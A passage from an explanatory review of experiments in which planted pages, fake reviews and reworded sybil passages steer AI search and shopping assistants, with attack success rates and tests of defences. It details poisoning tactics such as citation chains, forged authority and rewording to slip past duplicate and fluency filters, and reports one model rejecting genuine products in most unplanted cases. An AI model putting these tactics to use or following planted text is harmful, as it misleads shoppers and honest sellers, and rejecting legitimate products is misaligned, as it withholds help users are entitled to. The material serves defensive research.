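Planted pages can also influence an answer that does not recommend the product. For example, an answer might adopt a planted claim about what to look for in a password manager. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the seller's aim. They subtracted the score of the answer that the tested model gave without planted pages. They call a rise of at least 0.3 without an endorsement a "silent shift".

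With the citation chain, silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of the answers that did not endorse the product, compared with 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for separate agreement. The rate was 2.5% to 2.7% for hidden text and misleading snippets. Those two methods hardly ever worked, so their rate is probably close to what chance variation between answers would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near that level, with silent shifts in 3.0% of all its cases. Chance can explain only a small part of the 15.0% for the citation chain.

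Finance questions produced the fewest endorsements of the four subjects but the most silent shifts, 75 out of 183. A test that counts only endorsements would therefore make finance look like the safest subject.

### Six copies or six versions

Lee and Kim (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved text). They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, ten passages for each of 500 factual questions. Six passages supported the same false answer, two supported the correct one, and two were filler. The false passages were either nearly identical or worded differently from one another.

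| Model's answer | Six near-identical passages | Six differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| The planted false answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer (abstention) | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer (drift) | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Wording the planted passages differently made the planted answer almost six times as common. Bara's theorem describes this tactic, in which one message reworded many times can pass for several sources. The differently worded passages may also have contained more varied details, which could have made them more convincing.

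The near-identical copies lowered the model's accuracy slightly more than the reworded passages did. When the model failed to give the correct answer, it usually abstained or gave a wrong answer other than the planted one. Counting only planted answers would have missed most of these errors and abstentions.

Models also abstain and drift without planted passages, so the increase matters more than the total. Lee and Kim therefore ran a larger test with the reworded passages and looked at the questions that the same model had answered correctly from ordinary search results. In one version, with the passages in place, the model still answered 30% of these questions correctly, gave the planted answer to 26%, abstained on 31% and drifted on 12%. The drift figure may be slightly too high, because the scoring required an exact match and could reject correct answers that were worded differently.

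When an assistant abstains, the shopper gets no recommendation, even though honest reviews would have supported one. If it drifts, it could recommend an air fryer that is neither the best-supported choice nor the planted one. Neither outcome directly benefits the seller of the planted product, but both harm the shopper and the maker of the better product.

These percentages may not apply to shopping. A false date contradicts the passages that give the true date, so the model has to reject one or the other. But a list of five good air fryers can include a planted one without contradicting anything, and honest reviewers disagree so often that conflict between reviews is weak evidence of manipulation. Drift is also hard to measure when no single recommendation is correct.

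### What makes a source convincing

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, products and organisations, and asked them to choose between two answers. Most favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's claim appeared twice and a government's claim once, every model favoured the repeated claim.

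When a claim appeared twice under one user's name, the models' answer probabilities shifted by about 30 percentage points on average, almost as much as when the two copies were attributed to different users (34 points). When the claim appeared once under both users' names, the shift was only 6 points. The models apparently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

Repetition may have worked so well in Schuster and colleagues' test because the model had to choose an answer and could not abstain. In Lee and Kim's experiment, copies also drew the model away from the correct answer, but it could abstain or say something else. The forced choice doesn't explain SearchGEO's flat result, which comes from a different model and full written answers.

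Variety also helps when the sources are honest. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models about fictional events and gave them up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Extra copies and paraphrases of one document made no significant difference. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised the share of correct answers by between 17% and 47%. A model trained to ignore agreement among different sources might therefore lose this benefit.

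Ross and colleagues also cite GroupQA, a study with a contrary result. On controversial questions, paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more readily than the same number of different documents did. The effect of variety may therefore depend on whether the sources conflict and whether the question has a correct answer.

The appearance of authority seems to matter more in these experiments than in older ones. One older paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), gave models two real web paragraphs with opposite answers to a contentious question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Models were no more likely to side with a paragraph when scientific references were added to it, but they were considerably more likely to do so when it opened with a sentence stating the question it addressed.

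The models in that study, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date. The study also gave them no web addresses or page titles, whereas SearchGEO provided both. Either difference could explain why forged authority had more effect in the newer experiment.

### Why SearchGEO and FORGE disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of FORGE's cases but endorsed none of SearchGEO's products. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of the 12 models in FORGE (13.3%) and the highest of the 13 in SearchGEO (31.4%). Someone who chose an assistant using only one of these tests would therefore reject the one that did best in the other.

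SearchGEO's overall rates include hidden text and other methods that FORGE did not use. Its separate-agreement condition is a closer match to FORGE, because both plant the same invented name in the top three results. The table compares the four models that appear in both tests.

| Model | FORGE: brand swapped, Chinese | FORGE: whole text replaced, Chinese | FORGE: brand swapped, English | SearchGEO: separate agreement, English |
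|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 56% | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 85% | 50% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 24% | 47% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate of the four in every column except the first, which shows FORGE's main test. Gemini 3 Flash is far from resistant in any of the other columns.

The origin of the text explains part of this. On the 75 products that Luo and Chen tested both ways, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 47% with real pages in which a brand name had been swapped and 24% with invented reviews. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 19% to 56%. Luo and Chen suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.6 discounts articles whose style looks synthetic. Pages with a swapped brand name are still mostly written by people, so they contain fewer signs of synthetic text for such a model to detect. SearchGEO's pages were machine-written,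 although people edited them to remove obvious signs of this.

Language may explain some of the remaining difference. When Luo and Chen moved from Chinese to English in three matched categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 22% to 60%. Both rates moved towards SearchGEO's results, but the English test had only 30 products, and the products and pages changed along with the language. Nobody has tested invented reviews in English within FORGE, so it is unclear whether the effects of language and invented reviews add together.

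The kind of product could matter too. Eight of the 14 invented brands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended in English were restaurants, which SearchGEO does not cover. The model recommended three of ten invented brands of phones and other devices in FORGE, and none in SearchGEO's 11 questions about consumer software. These numbers are too small to show a real difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also be more careful when more is at stake, as with SearchGEO's questions about health, money and law. In four of the OpenClaw cases, Chen and colleagues instead asked for an add-on that could only read information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then stopped dismissing the genuine product, but gave a useful answer in only one case. Nobody has tested FORGE's everyday products in SearchGEO.

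Models in FORGE had to answer from ten fixed pages, while those in SearchGEO could keep searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably did not benefit much from finding clean results this way, since only about 36 of its 711 searches reached the live web. The others returned saved results, which could again include planted pages. Limiting the model to one search would directly test whether further searching helps, but nobody has run that test.

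FORGE and SearchGEO define success differently, but that explains little of the difference between their results. FORGE counts any answer that names the invented brand, while SearchGEO requires an endorsement. Yet 99% of the brands that FORGE counted were in the model's list of recommendations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the invented brand first in 30% of all its FORGE answers.

The instructions may matter more than the scoring. FORGE told models to give their recommendations directly, with brief reasons, and usually asked for five. A list of five can easily include a doubtful brand, and brief reasons leave little room to warn about it. Luo and Chen found that rewording the instructions made little difference, but they tested this on only two small open models.

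The two tests also gave different results for page position. In FORGE, a single altered page had much more effect in first place than anywhere else. In SearchGEO, three separately agreeing sources worked in 77% of cases at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. The citation chain worked in 69%, 64% and 65%. None of these SearchGEO differences is statistically significant, but with about 44 questions per position, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

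Three agreeing pages may stand out in any position, while a single page may stand out only at the top. The two position tests also used different models, six open ones in FORGE and only Gemini 3 Flash in SearchGEO. Testing one and three planted pages in each position on the same models would separate these explanations.

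## Which review-fraud signals an assistant can still see

In these experiments, the models could judge pages by little more than their text. Review sites catch fakes mainly with other evidence, such as how fast an account posts and which products share reviewers. An assistant can use that evidence only if it comes with the text, and search tools supply very little of it.

Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* says each search result Claude receives contains the page's address, title, age and content. None of these fields identifies an author or an account. The age is the date of the last update, so a forum thread that gained one comment yesterday shows the same date as one that gained fifty. Developers can allow or block whole sites, or sections of them, but not individual accounts. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before it reads them.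 That code could count repeated phrases, but it can't check an account's history because the results don't include it.

A full page contains more. Anysite's */yelp/businesses/reviews* describes a commercial service that copies reviews from Yelp's public pages, including each review's text, rating, time, photos, reactions and reviewer profile. Yelp's developer interface supplies some of this: according to CData's *API Data Provider* (2026), each review excerpt comes with a rating, time, user ID, name and link to the reviewer's profile.

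The table uses Yelp's developer interface as its example of a data agreement.

| Signal | Search snippet | Full page | Data agreement | Only the site has | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | About 25 words | All of it | Short excerpts | Reviews it has blocked or removed | Almost nothing |
| Near-duplicate text | Only among the results | Only among the pages opened | Only among the excerpts | Comparison with every review on the site | Almost nothing, since a language model can reword it |
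| Timing | At most the page's date | Date of each review | Time of each excerpt | Sign-in times | Weeks of delay |
| Account history | No | Name and profile link | User ID and profile link | Devices and internet addresses | Months of innocent posts, or the price of an old account |
| Reviewer–product links | No | Only by opening many profiles | Only among the excerpts | The whole network | A separate account for each review |
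| Verified purchase | Seldom | A label on sites such as Amazon | No such field | Orders and payments | A refund, about $19 for the $25 product in the earlier example |
| Rating distribution | At most an average | Usually shown | Ratings of the excerpts | Ratings it has removed | One five-star fake per two genuine reviews, to go from 3.5 to 4 stars |

Wording and duplication are the only signals an assistant can check from text alone, and they are also the easiest to fake. Timing and ratings are more promising for an assistant that opens the full page. If it loaded 200 dated reviews of an air fryer, it could look for a burst of uniform praise. But to find out how many of those reviewers had never reviewed anything else, it would also need to open up to 200 profiles. By comparison, the three research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested retrieved between 6 and 28 pages per question on average.

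### Looking for unnatural text

Two experiments tested text-based filters directly on planted material. Zhang and colleagues tried fluency, which security researchers often use to detect planted text. The standard measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ)],

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each one after reading those before it. Some earlier attacks used strings that a program had optimised to influence a model. They read like gibberish, so a filter could simply discard text with high perplexity.

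The researchers compared 300 genuine snippets of user-generated content with 300 others, matched for length, that had planted text added. They also tried log-rank, which measures how far down the model's list of guesses each actual word came, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models. On all three measures, lower scores mean more fluent text.

| Measure | Genuine snippets | Planted snippets | AUC |
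|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

(The perplexity scores are so low that they must be logarithms.)

The planted snippets were more fluent than the genuine posts on every measure. A filter that discards the least fluent text would therefore remove genuine posts first, with an AUC of about 0.325, which is worse than guessing.

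Reversing the filter would still flag too many genuine snippets. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, a perplexity threshold that catches half of the planted snippets also flags about 31% of the genuine ones. If one snippet in 20 were planted, only about 8% of the flagged snippets would be planted. The filter would also penalise people who write well, a mistake human readers already make. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, they often took flawless, highly rated reviews for fakes.

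The test may slightly understate how well fluency distinguishes planted snippets from genuine ones. Each planted snippet still contained its original genuine text, which would have reduced the difference between them, and the scores came from versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Zhang and colleagues did not test trained detectors such as Pangram, although a 25-word snippet contains little text for any detector to analyze. They estimated that asking a language model to judge every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls an agent makes, or 7% to 11% if it checked only user-generated content.

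Lee and Kim report a fluency filter that seems to do much better, flagging 99% of their groups of reworded passages, but they give no false-alarm rate. The filter apparently flagged anything with a perplexity below 100. By the same rough calculation, that threshold would also flag about 99% of the genuine snippets in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Looking for repeated text

Lee and Kim also tried two filters for detecting duplicates on their groups of six planted passages, where each group was either copied or reworded. The first filter divided the number of words two passages shared by the number that appeared in either, and flagged pairs that scored 0.6 or more. It caught every copied group but no reworded ones.

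The zero is partly a result of how the passages were prepared, because an earlier step had already limited their overlap to 0.6. But a seller could apply the same limit, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that wrote the passages.

The second filter compared meanings. A program called E5 turned each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The filter flagged passages whose similarity exceeded a threshold, and it caught all the copies at every threshold tested. The last column below is calculated from the false-alarm rate and the 45 pairs that ten pages form.

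| Similarity threshold | Reworded groups caught | Genuine pairs wrongly flagged | Expected false alarms among ten genuine pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% | 5.4 |

False alarms rise ninefold between the first two rows, and the filter still misses 14.2% of groups in the second. Catching most of those requires the 0.90 threshold, which multiplies false alarms by almost another factor of seven. Lee and Kim mistakenly describe the ninefold rise as the result of catching the last 14.2%.

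The middle threshold works fairly well. A false alarm there would do little harm if the assistant just counted the two similar pages as one, because it would lose one honest opinion in a typical set of ten.

Product reviews would probably be harder to sort. The genuine passages in this test came from Wikipedia, whereas honest reviews of one air fryer tend to resemble one another because owners repeat the same few points about noise, cleaning and chips. The planted passages were all about 100 words long and derived from a shared template. A test report, a news item and a forum thread, like those in SearchGEO, would resemble one another less. As Bara showed, even a filter that measured similarity perfectly would not establish whether texts had a common origin.

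### Assistants that review sites run themselves

Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), had more than 300 million users in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon says the assistant draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and the wider web.

Amazon's fraud detectors use much more than that. Fortune (2023) reported that they analyse sign-in activity and links between accounts. Amazon says they also use customers' reports of abuse and whether the seller has bought advertising, and that it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. Blocked reviews never reach the assistant, so it benefits from this private evidence even if it never sees it. But this protection doesn't extend to the other web pages the assistant reads.

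The review summaries Amazon introduced in 2023 used only reviews from verified purchases. This makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't exclude reviewers whom the seller refunds.

Yelp extended its assistant to the whole site in April 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Yelp launches new Assistant chatbot integrated into every part of the platform* (2026) reported. Yelp (2026) explains that in the version on business pages, a small model first selects the sources that suit the question. Some questions should rely on customers' reviews and photos, while a question about prices should rely on the menu. Yelp can make this choice because it knows which text came from the business and which from its customers, whereas an assistant that reads the open web has to guess.

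New reviews enter the Yelp assistant's search index within ten minutes. The assistant's safety classifier screens users' questions, not the reviews, so Yelp's separate review filter has to catch fakes quickly. That filter uses hundreds of signals. According to Yelp, it recommended about 70% of the roughly 22 million reviews posted in 2025 and declined to recommend 17%. Staff removed another 11%, and reviewers withdrew the rest.

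JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, gives the private evidence directly to a language model that investigates fraud rather than assisting shoppers (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *JARVIS*). For each suspicious review, a program finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. It then adds the accounts, devices and internet addresses behind them, along with other reviews from the same sources at around the same time. The model examines these connections and decides whether the review is deceptive.

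In a test on JD's reviews, this system had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 90.1%, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for the retailer's existing detector. Performance fell more when the researchers removed the accounts, devices and other linked entities than when they removed the related reviews. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is small and freely available, so the result owes more to JD's data than to the model's capability. But the researchers don't explain who labelled the test reviews, and the recall figure excludes any kinds of fake review that the labellers failed to recognise.

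### Assistants with licensed reviews

Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (July 2026) reported that Yelp was licensing reviews, ratings, photos and other business details to OpenAI. The deal lets Yelp make similar agreements with other AI companies. Reddit also licenses its data to OpenAI and Google, although the Google agreement was reportedly in doubt.

The report on the Yelp deal mentions no account records or fraud scores. Even without this evidence, Yelp's filter could do a lot to protect ChatGPT from fake reviews if Yelp supplies only the reviews it recommends. Whether Yelp leaves out the other reviews matters more than how many it supplies.

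Developers without a special agreement get far less. An older version of Yelp's *Frequently Asked Questions* for developers describes three excerpts per business, each about 160 characters long, with no way to choose which reviews they come from. The *Yelp Places API* product page lists up to seven on a more expensive plan. Each excerpt is under 30 words, hardly longer than a search snippet, but it comes from the start of the review, so it would include a disclosure in the first line.

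The user IDs would let a developer notice when the same person had reviewed two businesses. But according to the same FAQ, Yelp does not permit "analysis" of the data, which may rule out even this check.

Google gives developers one Gemini-written summary of a place's reviews, with a link to the reviews on Google Maps (*AI-powered review summaries*). Google can remove suspected fakes before Gemini writes the summary, but an assistant that reads only the summary can't tell how many diners are behind a line like "diners praise the dumplings", or when they wrote their reviews.

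### Ten pages from unrelated sites

An assistant that reads only the open web lacks the private records and usually has too few reviews to compare. JD.com receives more than 1.5 million new reviews a day, so the 30-day collection that JARVIS searches holds roughly 45 million. Google Maps users posted over a billion reviews in 2025 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). An assistant that reads ten search results might find a few dozen opinions.

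This difference in scale hurts network detection most, because a suspicious link is visible only to someone who sees both of the reviews that form it. In the invented example from the discussion of FRAUDAR, 50 paid accounts have each reviewed the same 20 products, and every product has 100 reviews. A site that compares two of these products finds all 50 shared reviewers.

Now suppose that an assistant sees k randomly chosen reviews of each product. Each paid account has a chance of k/100 of appearing in either set, so the expected number of shared reviewers is

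50 × (k/100)².

With three reviews of each product, the assistant would see an average of 0.045 shared reviewers, so it would notice even one only about 4% of the time. With seven, the chance is about 22%. Reading twice as many reviews reveals about four times as many shared reviewers, but the assistant would need to read nearly all the reviews to find as many as the site can.

Even that calculation works only if the assistant can recognise the same account twice. If its ten results include a Reddit thread, a YouTube video, two blogs and a magazine test, those sources have no user IDs in common. One person could have written the Reddit comment, made the video and run both blogs, and each would look like the work of a different person.

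No single review site could see this whole campaign either, because each has records only of what happened on its own site. An assistant at least sees the pieces side by side. Review sites partly make up for their limited records by watching users on other sites. In 2025, Yelp's staff identified more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals on other sites that seemed to be trading reviews, and reported over 1,020 cases to those sites, which acted on 60% of the reports.

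Review sites publish some of what they learn. Yelp placed 363 alerts on business pages in 2025 after it found many suspicious favourable reviews from one internet address, or reviewers with possible links to groups that trade reviews. An assistant could read such an alert by opening the page, even without access to the underlying records, but would probably miss it if it saw only a 25-word excerpt from a review there.

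## Tests of defences

Luo and Chen tested four defences in FORGE, always against an invented brand that they had swapped into the top three of ten pages. The table shows how each defence affected planted and genuine recommendations.

| Defence | Models | Planted recommendations removed | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about unfamiliar brands | 12 | None (the fooled rate rose from 43% to 53%) | Not reported |
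| Keep only brands the model names without searching | 6 | 95% | 68% |
| Keep only brands on at least three of the ten pages | 12 | 2% | 49% |
| Keep only brands on at least four pages | 12 | 90% | 63% |
| Keep only brands on at least five pages | 12 | 91% | 74% |
| Put editorial pages first | 6 | 17% | None deleted |

### Filters that delete brands

Luo and Chen asked a model to recommend five brands without giving it any web pages. They then deleted all other brands from the answer it had written using the corrupted pages. An invented brand has almost no chance of being among the five, but this filter also prevents web search from ever adding a brand to the model's own recommendations. It even deletes a well-known brand that the model would have ranked sixth. Checking only whether the model has heard of a brand would probably delete fewer genuine ones, but it would still exclude any air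 fryer brand launched after the model's training.

The agreement filter counts how many of the ten pages mention a brand and removes brands that fall below a threshold. The invented brand was on exactly three pages, so a threshold of three hardly ever removed it. The same threshold deleted half of the genuine recommendations, because many real brands appeared on only one or two pages. A threshold of four worked only because the simulated seller had put its brand on no more than three pages.

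Small sellers suffer most from this filter. Suppose that each honest page mentions a famous air fryer with probability 0.6 and an equally good one from a small maker with probability 0.2 (invented figures), independently of the other pages. The chance that at least four of ten pages mention a product is

1 − Σ C(10, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(10 − i), summed over i = 0 to 3,

where p is the probability for one page and C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i pages from ten. This gives 94.5% for the famous air fryer and 12.1% for the other. If the small maker replaces three of the pages with planted ones, it needs only one mention among the remaining seven, and its chance rises to 79%. The filter therefore gives an honest small maker a new reason to cheat.

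Restaurants would have particular trouble passing. In FORGE's restaurant category, 135 different names were each the most prominent on at least one of the 150 pages, compared with 74 in the home appliance category.

### Putting editorial pages first

Luo and Chen also tried reordering the pages without deleting any. They put editorial pages first, then commercial pages, then user-generated ones, and kept the search engine's order within each class. To classify the sites, they used a hand-made list of 63 domains and treated every other site as commercial. Across six open-weight models, the fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%.

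The reordering stopped a model from recommending the invented brand in 219 of 1,350 cases, but in 106 others the model recommended it only after the reordering. Those 106 cases probably arose partly because FORGE alters the top three pages whatever their class. Between 19% and 26% of the pages at each of those ranks were editorial, so the reordering kept them near the top. It would not help a seller who can plant text only on forums, so it may work better against such a seller than the average suggests. But the editorial class includes brands' own websites, so a manufacturer's list that ranks its own air fryer first would also move up.

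Luo and Chen report no comparison with a random page order. A single altered page had much less effect when it was not in first place, so shuffling the pages might also have lowered the fooled rate.

### Two warnings with opposite results

Luo and Chen warned the models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources, and to rank such brands lower or leave them out. With this warning, the fooled rate rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Four models got much worse: Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40% to 84%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 48% to 80%, Gemini 3 Flash from 13% to 44% and GPT-5.4 from 21% to 51%. The six open-weight models changed little on average, and the best result was an improvement of 8 points. The warning helped overall in only one of the 15 categories, skincare.

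Luo and Chen think the warning makes a model pay attention to a name that it would otherwise have ignored. The warning's wording suggests another explanation, because it tells the model to look for agreement. The invented brand was the most prominent name on three pages, while most real brands were the most prominent on only one, so a model that followed the instruction would have found more agreement about the invented brand than about its rivals. Testing a warning that didn't mention agreement would help to separate the two explanations.

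Chen and colleagues got the opposite result in SearchGEO with a longer prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. They gave the model a five-tier ranking of evidence and told it to check whether sites were authentic, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The table shows the attack success rate without and with this prompt.

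| Model | Forged authority | Separate agreement | Citation chain | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% → 25% | 73% → 55% | 66% → 68% | 31.4% → 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% → 18% | 34% → 14% | 61% → 45% | 20.1% → 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25% → 5% | 30% → 7% | 45% → 25% | 17.4% → 6.1% |

The last column also covers hidden text and misleading snippets. Nearly half of Gemini 3 Flash's overall improvement came from resisting one kind of hidden text, which worked in 18% of cases without the prompt and in none with it. The prompt did not help this model against the citation chain.

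Gemini 3 Flash is the only model in both tests, and the defensive prompt made its results worse in FORGE but better in SearchGEO. The addresses of the planted pages may be one reason. FORGE keeps the real address of each page it alters, so checking addresses would reveal nothing wrong, whereas SearchGEO's planted pages had invented addresses. Two other differences could also matter. Models in SearchGEO could run more searches to check a doubtful page, and Gemini 3 Flash had much less room to improve in FORGE, where it started at 13%, than against SearchGEO's separately agreeing pages, where it started at 73%. Both prompts ask for several independent sources, so that request does not always do harm. Nobody has tried both prompts on the same pages, and neither study reports how its prompt affected genuine recommendations.

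Other instructions can affect the results as much as a warning. Chen and colleagues also ran the three models with the default setup of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. They made small changes to the setup so the results would be comparable. The overall success rate fell for DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7. For Gemini 3 Flash it rose slightly, and its rate for forged authority rose from 27% to 59%. The researchers did not identify which part of the setup caused these differences.

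### Resistance that rejects genuine products

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which endorsed none of SearchGEO's invented products, also dismissed OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons in eight of ten cases without planted pages. Chen and colleagues then asked it three questions about Hermes Agent, a similar program, and eight about ordinary developer tools. It did not dismiss the software in any of its answers. The problem may be specific to OpenClaw, but zero rejections in eleven questions is also compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 24%.

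A test that contains only invented products cannot show whether an assistant would also reject real ones. In each of a further 18 cases, spread over OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's own add-ons, the researchers planted three pages recommending the same fake add-on. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the fakes and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but an assistant that rejected every product would have scored the same.

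### Leaving out user-generated sites

Zhang and colleagues removed eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from the search results of the research agent Co-STORM, so text planted on those platforms could no longer reach it. The agent did not search for replacement pages, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2.

The measured loss was small. A language model called Prometheus graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed in meaning fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

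Zhang and colleagues think these measures understate the loss. The grades mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and the measure of variety misses some of what makes informal, first-person accounts distinctive. The grades also do not measure whether the recommended restaurants are good, so a report that replaced a diner's complaint with a paragraph from the restaurant's website could score just as well.

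Blocking might do more harm to other agents, such as OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question, 23% of them user-generated. A seller could also still use smaller forums, blogs or paid articles that are not on the blocklist.

The same researchers tested whether manipulation could be detected in the finished report. They compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score that is 1 for texts with the same meaning. For Co-STORM, these pairs scored 0.857 on average, while pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.723. The planted text had changed only a small part of each manipulated report, so the report did not stand out.

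This comparison is lenient, since reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. If such pairs typically scored 0.95, a score of 0.857 might be suspicious. But an assistant in use could not make the comparison, because it has no report that it knows to be clean.

### Answering from each page separately

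Screening pages for fluency or repeated wording doesn't reliably find planted text either, so some researchers try to limit how much any one page can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

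In one version, the program counts how many of the answers contain each keyword, so an answer that repeats a keyword still adds only one to its count. The program then discards the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again. In another version, the program combines the groups' predictions for each next word. The predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, which limits how far one group can shift the result.

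On the RealtimeQA question set, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time when nobody attacked it, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay right whatever an attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. RobustRAG cut the success rate of simulated attacks from over 90% to about 10%. These tests used models that are now long out of date and focused on one planted passage among ten.

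The guarantee can hold only if honest passages that help answer the question outnumber the planted ones. For example, if an assistant reads ten pages about air fryers, three of them planted by a seller, and gives each page one vote, at least four of the other seven must contain useful information.

| Question | Honest votes | Planted votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the basket go in the dishwasher? All seven honest pages say no. | 7 | 3 | Honest answer |
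| Same question, but only two honest pages mention it. | 2 | 3 | Planted answer |
| Which air fryer is best? The seven honest pages favour six different models. | 2 for the leader, 1 for each of the others | 3 | Planted product |

The planted pages win the second vote because only two honest pages address the question. In the third vote, all seven honest pages give an opinion, but they disagree, so three planted pages are enough to beat each honest favourite.

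More generally, if the leading answer has n₁ honest votes and the runner-up has n₂, then m planted pages cannot change the winner as long as

n₁ − n₂ > m.

If the leader's margin over the runner-up, n₁ − n₂, is m or less, a seller with m votes can give them all to the runner-up and at least force a tie. In FORGE, ten pages about restaurants typically had nine different leading names. One restaurant then leads on two pages and the others on one each, so the margin is 1 and a single planted page can produce a tie.

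Grouping the pages can make matters worse. If ten pages are split into neighbouring pairs, planted pages in first, third and fifth place can corrupt three of the five answers.

An assistant that recommends several products does not need to choose a single best one. It could keep every product that enough pages mention, but this would be the same as the agreement filter and would harm small sellers in the same way.

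### Removing contradictions and weighting sources

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that RobustRAG loses too much information when it combines answers. They report that it performs poorly without an attack and struggles with long answers, although Xiang and colleagues' result on RealtimeQA shows no such loss.

Their own system also has the model answer from each page separately, but uses those answers only to decide which pages to keep. A second program checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of pages that the search engine ranked higher. The model then reads the chosen pages together and writes the answer.

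If the program detects contradictions perfectly, the system keeps exactly the honest pages as long as fewer than half of all the pages are planted. If the program makes mistakes, the proof holds only if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the rate of false contradictions between honest answers is below 1/(2m) for m honest pages, or 6.25% for eight. Even then, the proof only shows that success becomes nearly certain as the number of pages grows. In tests with false statements and planted instructions, Shen and colleagues found that their system resisted attacks better than earlier methods and stayed accurate when there was no attack.

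The proof assumes that honest pages agree with one another and that planted pages contradict them. Recommendations often break both assumptions. In the third vote above, the program might treat different choices of "best air fryer" as a contradiction. The largest consistent set would then be the three planted pages, and the system would discard all seven honest ones. If the program treated the choices as compatible opinions, the system would keep all ten pages, including the planted ones.

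For longer lists of results, Shen and colleagues draw small samples of pages, favouring the more reliable ones, and combine the answers. They could measure reliability by search rank, number of citations or a score learned by a program. They argue that search rank is useful because sellers find it harder to corrupt the top results than the lower ones. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

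FORGE's pages support the more cautious view. User-generated pages filled 52% of first places but only 19% of places four to ten. A seller who can add a comment to a top-ranked page doesn't need to get a new page to the top.

A different drawback of weighting sources by type is that it discounts honest forum posts along with planted ones. If a magazine test counts as 1 and a forum post as 0.25 (invented weights), three planted posts add up to 0.75 and lose to one test. Posts from three honest owners who found that the basket's coating peeled after six months would lose too, even though a week-long magazine test of the air fryer could not have revealed the problem. A system could learn which accounts deserve more weight, as in the earlier scheme that limits new accounts' influence, but shopping assistants rarely get feedback on whether their advice was good.

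### Proposals to trace where evidence comes from

Chen and colleagues argue that warnings cannot replace checks on the evidence itself. They propose that assistants track where claims come from, check whether sources are independent, and verify chains of citations. They tested none of these proposals.

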